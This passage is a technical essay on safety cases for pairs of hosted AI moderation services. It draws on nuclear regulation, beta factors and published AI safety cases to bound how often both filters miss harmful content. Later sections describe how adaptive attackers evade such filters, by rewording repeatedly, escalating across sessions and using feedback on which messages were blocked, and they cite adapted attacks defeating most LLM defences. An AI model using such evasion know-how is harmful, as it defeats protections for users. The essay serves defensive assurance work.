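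Buyers often used to have to survey the supplier to check a device's dependability. In November 2022, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items*, a guide that allows them, with some clarifications, to rely on a certificate under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The certificate gives the device a *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. According to NRC slides on the proposal, the certification process can replace the buyer's survey as evidence of dependability. The buyer still has to verify the other critical characteristics.

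A deployer could borrow the practices of listing critical characteristics and combining methods. For a second moderation service, the list might include the share of the first service's misses that the second service catches, its false-alarm rate, and whether the vendor announces changes. No certificate comparable to a SIL covers these characteristics. SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates mostly concern a company's processes and controls.

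Dedication fits hosted services poorly in two other ways. It applies to a particular part, often down to its software revision, so a vendor that updates a hosted model is in effect replacing a relay without the plant's knowledge. Dedication also evaluates whether one part will work, not whether two parts will fail together. A plant could properly dedicate two controllers from different makers that contain the same chip, and a deployer could separately approve two services that run the same guard model.

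### Instruments whose makers keep the code secret

British nuclear regulators have dealt with a closer equivalent of the hosted classifier, the "smart" instrument. This is a sensor, valve controller or similar device with a small processor inside. The plant's operators can adjust a few settings but can't change what the device does, much as a deployer can move a threshold but not alter the model. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK*, explains that much of the evidence about such a device is the maker's commercial secret. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still expects the plant's assessors to see it, often under a non-disclosure agreement.

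ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) asks for two kinds of evidence. The first is that the maker developed the device well. The second comes from checks that people independent of the maker carry out, preferably with different methods. ONR expects the plant to make reasonable efforts to get the source code, whatever the device's safety class. If the maker refuses, the consequences depend on the class:

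- For Class 3, the least demanding, the plant may be able to justify the device without the code if it does more testing. It would normally claim that the device fails on no more than 1 in 10 demands, and never better than 1 in 100.
- For Class 2, the normal claim is 1 in 100. ONR expects analysis of the code, but if every reasonable attempt to get it fails, the plant may be able to use statistical testing instead.
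- For Class 1, relevant good practice requires rigorous analysis of the code.

Statistical testing here means running many realistic, randomly chosen tests without a single failure. According to ONR, it takes about 46,000 such tests to show, with 99% confidence, that a system fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. By the same arithmetic, it takes 459 tests for a limit of 1 in 100 and 44 for 1 in 10. A moderation service that misses 10% of harmful items would have only a 1% chance of passing all 44. A deployer therefore can't use a test that permits no failures and has to estimate the miss rate instead.

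The more useful idea is to make the claim depend on how much of the system the operator can inspect. Without a robust justification, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits the claim for any computer-based system to a failure rate of about 3 in 10. It is also wary of operators who combine several weak systems to support one strong claim. Its guidance is that computer-based systems not designed to the standard of a full safety system should together be credited with a failure rate of about 1 in 10 at best. If a deployer used three moderation services that each miss 30% of harmful content and multiplied the rates, it would calculate a combined miss rate of 2.7%. An inspector applying ONR's rule would allow a claim of about 10%.

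ONR says it "remains an open question despite significant research" whether an operator can show that two complex computer systems fail independently, and so multiply their failure rates. The Sizewell B reactor needed protection that would fail on only 1 in 10 million demands. Its operator reached that figure by multiplying 1 in 1,000 for the main protection system by 1 in 10,000 for the backup, but the argument relied on the backup being simple hardware rather than a second computer. ONR may accept two computer systems as a special case, after a full technical examination and, where warranted, an outside assessment.

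Unlike a hosted service, a smart instrument belongs to the plant that uses it, which is a big advantage. Its software stays the same unless someone updates it, and ONR requires the tested configuration to be identical to the one in use. If a vendor replaces the model behind a hosted service halfway through a test, the deployer has partial tests of two different systems.

### Assuming that some failures are common

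Engineers who can't measure joint failures often assume a rate for them. The usual tool is the *beta factor*, β, which Yang defines as the conditional probability that a common cause disables the other channels too. A channel here is one of several components that do the same job. If each of two channels fails on a share $p$ of demands, then roughly

$$\text{joint failure rate} \approx \beta p + \left((1-\beta)p\right)^2$$

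The first term covers common causes, such as a flood or a shared design fault, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

Suppose two shutdown valves each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, and 5% of those failures have a common cause that disables both valves (β = 5%). Common causes then disable both on 0.05 × 0.001 of demands, or 50 per million. Coincidental failures add (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.9 per million, for a total of about 51. If the valves failed independently, both would fail on only one demand per million. Almost all the joint failures come from common causes, so raising β to 10% nearly doubles the rate, to about 101 per million.

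IEC 61508-6, the part of the standard with guidance on such calculations, includes a checklist for choosing β. A system earns points, which lower its β, for measures such as physically separating the channels, using different technologies, having designers who didn't communicate, and having different people maintain the channels at different times. For a pair of channels, β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the processors that make decisions, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and devices such as valves.

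A deployer should not use these numbers. In the running example, services A and B each miss 10% of harmful items and jointly miss 4.6%, which corresponds to a β of about 43%. Even the worst score on the checklist gives a β of only 10%, which predicts a joint miss rate of 1.8%. The checklist is for hardware failures, which often have physical causes such as heat, damp and wear, and it does not estimate how often two pieces of software will make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's programs are weak evidence for a low β, because they rarely failed and some pairs were far worse than the average, which was only about a 1.8% chance that a given other program failed when one did.

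The beta factor is more useful as a way of thinking about a pair, because the engineer starts with a positive number for common failures and must justify any reduction. A deployer could likewise start with the φ of 0.3 to 0.6 suggested earlier and lower it only after a joint-miss test. Neither number covers a deliberate attack. Someone who finds a wording that passes both services can send it repeatedly, and the joint miss rate for those messages is 100%.

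### What US nuclear guidance accepts as diversity

NRC reviewers assess digital protection systems using a document called BTP 7-19, which assumes that a hidden software fault could disable every copy of a system at once. The applicant normally has to show that the plant would still stay within safety limits, or provide a different means of doing the same job. The applicant can also rule the fault out, for example by showing that the system is diverse enough inside that a single fault can't disable all of it, or by using a device simple enough to test exhaustively. No language model is that simple, so only the diversity option would be open to a moderation pair.

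A companion report, NUREG/CR-7007, divides diversity into several types, including the design, the manufacturer, the processing equipment, the function, the people and methods behind the product, the input signal and the software logic. It describes three broad strategies, in decreasing order of diversity. The first pairs two technologies, such as analogue circuits and a digital computer. The second pairs different approaches within one technology, such as an ordinary processor and a chip with the logic built into its circuits. The third pairs two designs of the same general kind, such as two makes of processor. The report scores combinations largely by expert judgement and past practice, so a high score is not a measurement of how often both parts of a pair fail together.

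By these standards, two hosted moderation services are not very diverse. They come from different manufacturers and probably different teams. But they do the same job with the same input, and if both use language models, they also share a technology. That would put them close to the least diverse of the three strategies, and they could fall below it if they also share a base model.

A deployer could use the list of types to decide what to change without knowing how either service works. A blocklist is a different technology, though a limited one. A second check that uses a different signal may be more useful. It could look at the account's age, how many strangers it has messaged that day, or how many users have reported it. This check would flag some innocent newcomers and miss harmful posts from established accounts, so the deployer would still have to measure how often both checks miss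 the same harmful post. An attacker would also need a different way to evade it, because rewording a message doesn't change the sending account's history.

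## What can a safety case claim about two services it cannot inspect?

A safety case can claim a measured upper limit on the share of harmful content that both hosted services miss, if the deployer specifies the traffic, thresholds and service versions used in the measurement. In the running example, the deployer can claim a joint miss rate below 6%, but not that the services fail independently or that their joint miss rate is 1%, the product of their individual miss rates. The 6% claim doesn't depend on how either service works, so being unable to inspect them limits the deployer less than it might expect.

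### How a safety case is built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its *claims* are statements that can be true or false. The *evidence* includes test results, contracts and logs, and the *arguments* explain why the evidence justifies the claims. A *defeater* is a reason a claim may be false or an argument may not work. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend that each step of an argument be deductive, meaning its conclusion must be true if the claims beneath it are.

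Suppose a chat platform carries a million messages a day, and its deployer wants to claim that fewer than 1,800 harmful messages a day reach users on average. That claim could rest on three others:

1. No more than 3% of messages are harmful, which makes at most 30,000 a day.
2. Services A and B together miss fewer than 6% of harmful messages.
3. The product blocks every message that either service flags.

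If all three are true, the top claim follows by arithmetic. Each has its own defeaters. The third, for example, is false if the product delivers messages whenever a service times out. The deployer has to look for defeaters and answer them, weaken the claim, or record them as open. It has to argue separately that 1,800 is tolerable, which depends on whether the messages are mostly insults or threats.

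The deductive rule is a good defence against the multiplication argument. "The services come from different companies, so they fail independently" is deductive only if the deployer adds the premise that services from different companies always fail independently. Few people would accept that premise once they saw it written down.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
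|---|---|---|
| A and B come from different vendors | Contracts and company records | A common owner |
| A and B have separate lineage | Full lists of components from both vendors, or an audit of weights, data and invoices | A shared base model, teacher, dataset or source of labels; a question that a supplier left unanswered; a new version |
| B catches some of what A misses | Checked examples from a joint-miss test | The examples were harmless and B flagged them wrongly; a new version |
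| The joint miss rate on stated traffic is below a bound | A large joint-miss test on a random sample | Wrong labels, overlooked harm, or a change in traffic, thresholds or versions |
| A and B fail independently | A test that rules out any joint miss rate far from the product | A joint miss rate clearly above or below the product |

Resellers can make the first claim true but useless, as with the two products that both run Llama Guard 3.

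The claims are ranked by how hard they are to support, but a deployer doesn't have to establish them in order. Two guard models from a single vendor could meet the fourth claim without meeting the first or second, because the bound depends only on what gets through. Investigating whether the models have separate lineages still helps the deployer decide what to test.

Independence is the hardest claim to support, and a deployer doesn't need it if it can support the fourth claim. The earlier pair with complementary weaknesses, for example, would fail a strict test of independence because its joint miss rate is lower than it would be if the two services failed independently.

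One defeater of the fourth claim is easy to overlook because it lies in the deployer's own policy. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that an error in a specification passes every check made against that specification. If the policy does not forbid a new kind of fraud, the labellers mark it harmless, both services let it through, and the joint-miss test records no miss.

### What the running example supports

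Services A and B each missed 100 of 1,000 harmful items, and both missed the same 46. The deployer could put three different numbers in its safety case:

| Basis | Joint miss rate | Harmful messages a day, of 30,000 | Can the deployer claim it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate miss rates, with no assumption | 10% at most in the test; 11.7% after allowing for chance | 3,500 | Yes |
| The 46 joint misses | Below 5.9% | 1,800 | Yes |
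| Product of the separate rates | 1% | 300 | No |

The first row gives the upper limit explained earlier, which needs no joint count. But each service's 10% is an estimate from 1,000 items, so a claim with 95% confidence has to allow for a rate of up to 11.7%.

The figure in the second row is slightly below the 6.1% given earlier because it uses a one-sided limit. The measured rate was 4.6%, but the deployer can't claim "below 5%" because a true rate of 5.5% could easily have produced 46 or fewer joint misses.

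The deployer's test has ruled out the third row. A safety case that used the product would claim at most 300 harmful messages a day, but the same test's best estimate is 1,380.

### A claim the deployer could write

This version is illustrative, and its details are invented.

> We are 95% confident that fewer than 6% of harmful chat messages get past both service A (version 4.2) and service B (version 2.0). "Harmful" means hate, threats, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, or scams, as our policy of 1 September 2026 defines them. A message counts as caught if A scores it 0.40 or higher in any category or B rates it "medium" or worse. We drew 33,000 text messages at random from October 2026, before any blocking, and found 1,000 harmful ones. We sent these to both services on 10–12 November, and 46 got past both. The claim covers the five categories together, not each category or language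 separately, and does not cover images or people who reword messages to get past the services. Our labellers may have overlooked harmful messages that both services also missed, and this defeater is still open. Each week we resend 500 fixed items, including the 54 that only B caught. The claim expires on 12 February 2027, or sooner if either vendor changes its model, we change a threshold, or a weekly check fails.

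The open defeater matters even if the labellers overlooked only two harmful messages that both services also missed. The true count would then be 48 of 1,002, and the upper limit would rise to about 6.1%. A deployer that wanted more margin could claim 7% instead, which would still hold if the labellers had overlooked about ten joint misses. If reviewers instead found that 10 of the 46 were harmless, the limit would fall to about 4.8%.

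The claim doesn't cover who made the services or how they were made. If the deployer also has a lineage audit, it can cite the auditor's statement as separate evidence, but that wouldn't change the 6%.

### Do layers from different fields fail separately?

Some designers infer a low joint miss rate from how they chose their layers. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots, drawing on network security, formal verification, the immune system, aviation safety and cryptography. The argument is that layers from different fields look at different features of a message, so they should rarely fail on the same message. If four of the layers failed independently, a gradually escalating attack would succeed 0.045% of the time. Patil doesn't rely on that figure and also gives a pessimistic estimate of about 8%, which assumes the layers are strongly correlated.

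To support the argument, Patil defines the *feature overlap* of two layers as

$$\omega = \frac{I(X_1; X_2)}{\min(H(X_1), H(X_2))}$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the features that the layers extract, $I$ is the information the two sets of features share, and $H$ is the total information in each. The failure correlation is then supposed to be no greater than $\omega$ plus a small allowance for attacks that would beat any detector. The proof in the appendix actually arrives at the square root of $\omega$, which is a weaker limit. For an overlap of 0.05, it allows a correlation of 0.22 rather than 0.05, before the allowance.

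Even the weaker limit doesn't hold in general. Suppose each layer extracts 100 bits from a message and the two layers share only one bit, which records whether the message is in a language that neither handles well. The overlap is 0.01, so the limit on the correlation is 0.1 plus the allowance. But if half of the harmful messages are in that language, and both layers miss exactly those, φ is 1. The correlation depends less on how much information the layers share than on whether the shared part determines their failures.

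Patil also assumed the overlap values, 0.05 to 0.15 for layers from different fields, instead of measuring them. Patil's own simulation allows a rough check. It ran four of the layers on 416 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. A semantic filter, which compares a message's meaning with known attacks, caught 70.9% of the requests (295), and adding the other three layers raised the total by one request, to 71.2% (296).

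One of the three, an anomaly detector inspired by the immune system, caught 70 of the requests on its own. It caught at most one of the 121 requests that the semantic filter missed, but would have caught about 20 if the two had failed independently. φ between the two is about 0.27, close to the maximum of 0.29 that their miss rates allow. It is also below 0.39, the top of the range that Patil's formula gives for layers from different fields (again before the allowance). A pair can therefore satisfy the formula even when the second layer adds almost nothing.

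The likely reason is that the two layers have similar inputs despite their different origins. The anomaly detector was inspired by the immune system, but five of its six measurements come from the same numerical representation of meaning, produced by a language model, that the semantic filter uses.

HarmBench uses single requests, which makes it a hard test for layers designed to follow whole conversations. On 40 simulated attacks that escalated over 10 to 15 turns, the semantic filter caught 75% and the four layers together caught all 40. Patil wrote those attacks, so real ones may be harder to catch, but tracking a conversation probably catches some attacks that reading one message would miss.

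Patil acknowledges that the correlation between layers still needs measuring, and proposes switching layers off one at a time and recording which attacks only one layer catches. A deployer with two hosted services can use the joint-miss test for the same purpose, by counting what gets past both. That count would replace an argument about where the layers came from.

### When multiplying is legitimate

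There is a sound argument for multiplying two probabilities, but only one of them is a failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system that either of two channels can make safe. Channel A is complex and fails occasionally. Channel B is so simple that it may be *perfect*, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. The problem came from the Sizewell B reactor, where simple hardware backed up a system with about 100,000 lines of code.

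Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect. Then

$$\text{probability that both fail} \le p_A \times p_B$$

If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, the argument assumes the worst case, in which B fails every time A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B contains a flaw is a fixed fact about B that doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Once both probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular demand is therefore no evidence about whether B has a flaw, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. Difficult inputs invalidate the usual multiplication argument but not this one, because it already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every input that A does.

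Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and both channels could share a misunderstanding of what the system must do. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term $C$ for faults common to both, and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for a critical system. If A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the product is 1 in 100,000, and adding $C$ brings the total to about 2 in 100,000.

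A single failure in testing disproves the claim that B is perfect. In the running example, service B missed 100 items, so it is certainly imperfect and $p_B$ is 1. The formula then gives 10% × 1 = 10%, which the deployer could already claim with no assumption. No statistical classifier is likely to do better, because they learn from examples and always get some cases wrong.

A fixed rule might qualify for a very narrow claim. Suppose a deployer keeps a list of 500 scam links and blocks any message that contains one. Engineers can test and review that code thoroughly. If service A misses 10% of messages with a listed link, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the matching code has a flaw, at most 0.1% of such messages get past both, plus whatever the deployer allows for common faults. The list will miss scam links registered later, so for a claim about all scams it is imperfect from the day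 it goes live.

### How published AI safety cases treat layers

AI developers often appeal to *defence in depth*, which means using several protections so that a system stays safe when some fail. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Google DeepMind explicitly appeals to it for preventing misuse, and OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its approach to safety. Defence in depth is a good reason to use more than one layer, but it doesn't establish how much harm gets through all of them.

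Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The first is an argument that the model isn't capable of serious harm. The second is an argument that safeguards keep the risk tolerably low for a model that is capable of it. A case about two moderation services belongs to the second kind, so it depends on evidence about the safeguards.

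*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes getting that evidence by having a red team (people paid to attack the system) test the safeguards as a whole. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and the red team tries to get them fulfilled. Each member's results give a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Testing the layers together avoids most of the independence problem, because any shared weakness shows up in the curves. The problem could return when the developer adjusts the curves for safeguards it assessed separately, such as account bans. If the people best at fooling the filters are also best at avoiding bans, a simple adjustment would make the system look safer than it is.

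*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest treatment of shared failures, in a draft safety case for "RobotCorp", an invented robot maker that wants an AI agent to write some of its code. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Part of the argument is that the company's checks will catch harmful code before it enters the product. That holds only if four properties of the checks each meet their targets and no two of them share a way of failing. The paper's table of defeaters lists this condition as open, with high severity.

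The same draft claims that RobotCorp checks the code with several automated tools that use "non-correlated detection methods". The defeater recorded beside that claim is that the tools are "assumed to be diverse because they were chosen to be", which would also apply to many pairs of moderation services. To answer it, the case calls for measuring whether the tools miss the same things, which nobody has done yet. A tool that the AI agent helped to build doesn't count towards the diversity requirement, since it could share the agent's blind spots. Any change of model also requires a fresh validation before the agent is allowed to add code to the product again.

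Several tools together catch more than one tool would unless their misses coincide completely, which they don't in the running example. Barrett and colleagues overstate the point when they write that if the tools miss the same things, the whole set catches no more than one tool would. An open defeater marks where the case needs more evidence but, as the team notes, doesn't mean that the case will fail.

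AI developers don't currently give customers safety cases for their models. Barrett and colleagues argue that if they did, customers could build their own cases on top of them. A moderation vendor could similarly supply tested miss rates, known weaknesses and a promise to announce changes. The deployer would still have to measure how often both services miss the same content, because neither vendor can know what the other misses.

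In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) still defend multiplying the layers' failure rates as a starting point. In their example, a model refuses 60% of direct attacks, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 6% get through if the layers fail independently. They then list ways in which this assumption fails. For example, layers built from one model family miss the same input, and filters trained on English all miss a Telugu message typed in Latin letters. They defend the calculation because it shows which attacks have only one control and which have none. None of the three layers in their example can detect a request for documents the user isn't allowed to see, so all such requests get through until the deployer adds access controls. This makes the calculation useful for planning, but a safety case can't cite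 the 6% as a result.

### May the deployer call the pair "diverse"?

Suppose the deployer knows only that A and B come from different companies. It writes "we use two diverse moderation services" in its safety case, and a reviewer objects.

The deployer has respectable support for calling the two services diverse without claiming that they fail independently. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reports that in nuclear safety, "diversity" often refers narrowly to design features, while "independence" is the separate requirement that a common cause can't overcome several layers at once. There is also evidence that diversity helps. Littlewood and Rushby call it "somewhat unfair" to treat the experiments on redundant software as a case against using several versions. The experiments found large average benefits, and Airbus flight-control systems with diverse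 software had flown for years with apparently no critical failure where the diversity applied. A reviewer who bans the word "diverse" may lead the deployer to treat a second vendor as no better than a second copy of the first service, and to cancel a service that was catching half of the first one's misses.

The reviewer replies that different vendor names don't establish even diversity of design. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may share: training data, model lineage, training methods and vendor, the surrounding tools, the type of check, and the standard they check against. Changing the vendor removes only one of these and part of another, and vendors typically share training data. Ghanem also criticises IEEE 1012, a standard for independent checking of software, which calls for technical, managerial and financial independence between organisations. Two companies could have all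 three kinds of independence and still license the same model.

Readers may also take "diverse" to mean more than the deployer intended. Many will assume that two diverse services rarely fail together, and some will multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both fail. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of technical notes on self-driving cars, describes diversity as fundamental to high levels of safety, but it also calls the correlation between diverse channels' failures a robust result that experiments have replicated, so a reader who knows only the first point will be misled.

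If the deployer knows only the vendors' names, the reviewer has the better argument. The deployer can accurately write "We use services from two vendors", and that covers everything it can support. If it knows about a real difference in design, it can state the difference, as in "one service uses a language model and the other a fixed list of terms". It needs some evidence about failures before it calls the services "diverse" without qualification.

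A deployer can use a small pilot to measure how much a second service helps. Suppose service A misses 20 of 200 harmful items and service B catches 5 of those 20. The deployer can then claim with 95% confidence that B catches at least 10% of what A misses on that traffic. This claim is more useful to a reader than calling the services "diverse", and it better justifies keeping the second contract. Before the pilot, the deployer can still write that it expects the second service to help, based on experience with redundant systems elsewhere, but hasn't yet measured by how much. That expectation is a fair reason to buy the service, as long as the safety case doesn't use it to claim a lower joint miss rate.

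### Why the bound does not cover people who adapt

The 6% bound is an average over the messages that people sent in October. Most of these people either weren't trying to get past the filters or gave up after one attempt. Someone who keeps trying drops each wording that fails and looks for one of the few that both services miss, so their messages aren't a random sample of October's.

Suppose each new wording of a harmful message has a 4.6% chance of passing both services, and the attempts are independent. After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is about 90%. Real attempts aren't independent. Rewordings of one message are similar, so they may all fail, but attackers also learn from each result, so later attempts are more likely to work. The joint-miss test measures neither effect, so the deployer can't correct the 6% to allow for attackers.

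Experience with other defences suggests that the correction could be huge. Patil cites a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich attacked 12 defences for language models. Most of these defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded. The original tests may have been accurate for the attacks they used, but those attacks weren't adapted to the defence.

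Patil calls an adaptive attacker the most challenging threat for CivicShield too. The attacker could use several sessions to learn the system's limits, then open a new one and build up slowly with harmless questions. The limits of two services that each see one message at a time would be even easier to learn, especially if the product reveals which messages it blocked.

A deployer that worries about determined attackers needs a second claim with its own evidence, and the red-team method in the example safety case is a sensible model. The claim might read: "Three experienced testers, each with 40 hours and an ordinary user account, got no more than 5 of 50 harmful requests past the live product in November 2026." Because this claim is about attacker effort, it can also reflect safeguards that barely affect the joint miss rate on ordinary traffic, such as limits on repeated attempts, bans,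 and error messages that don't reveal which service blocked the request. Its main defeater is a better attacker than the three testers, which the deployer can't rule out. Somebody may also publish a wording that works, which people with no skill could then use. The deployer should therefore withdraw this claim as soon as such a wording appears, even if neither vendor has changed anything and the 6% claim has weeks left before it expires.
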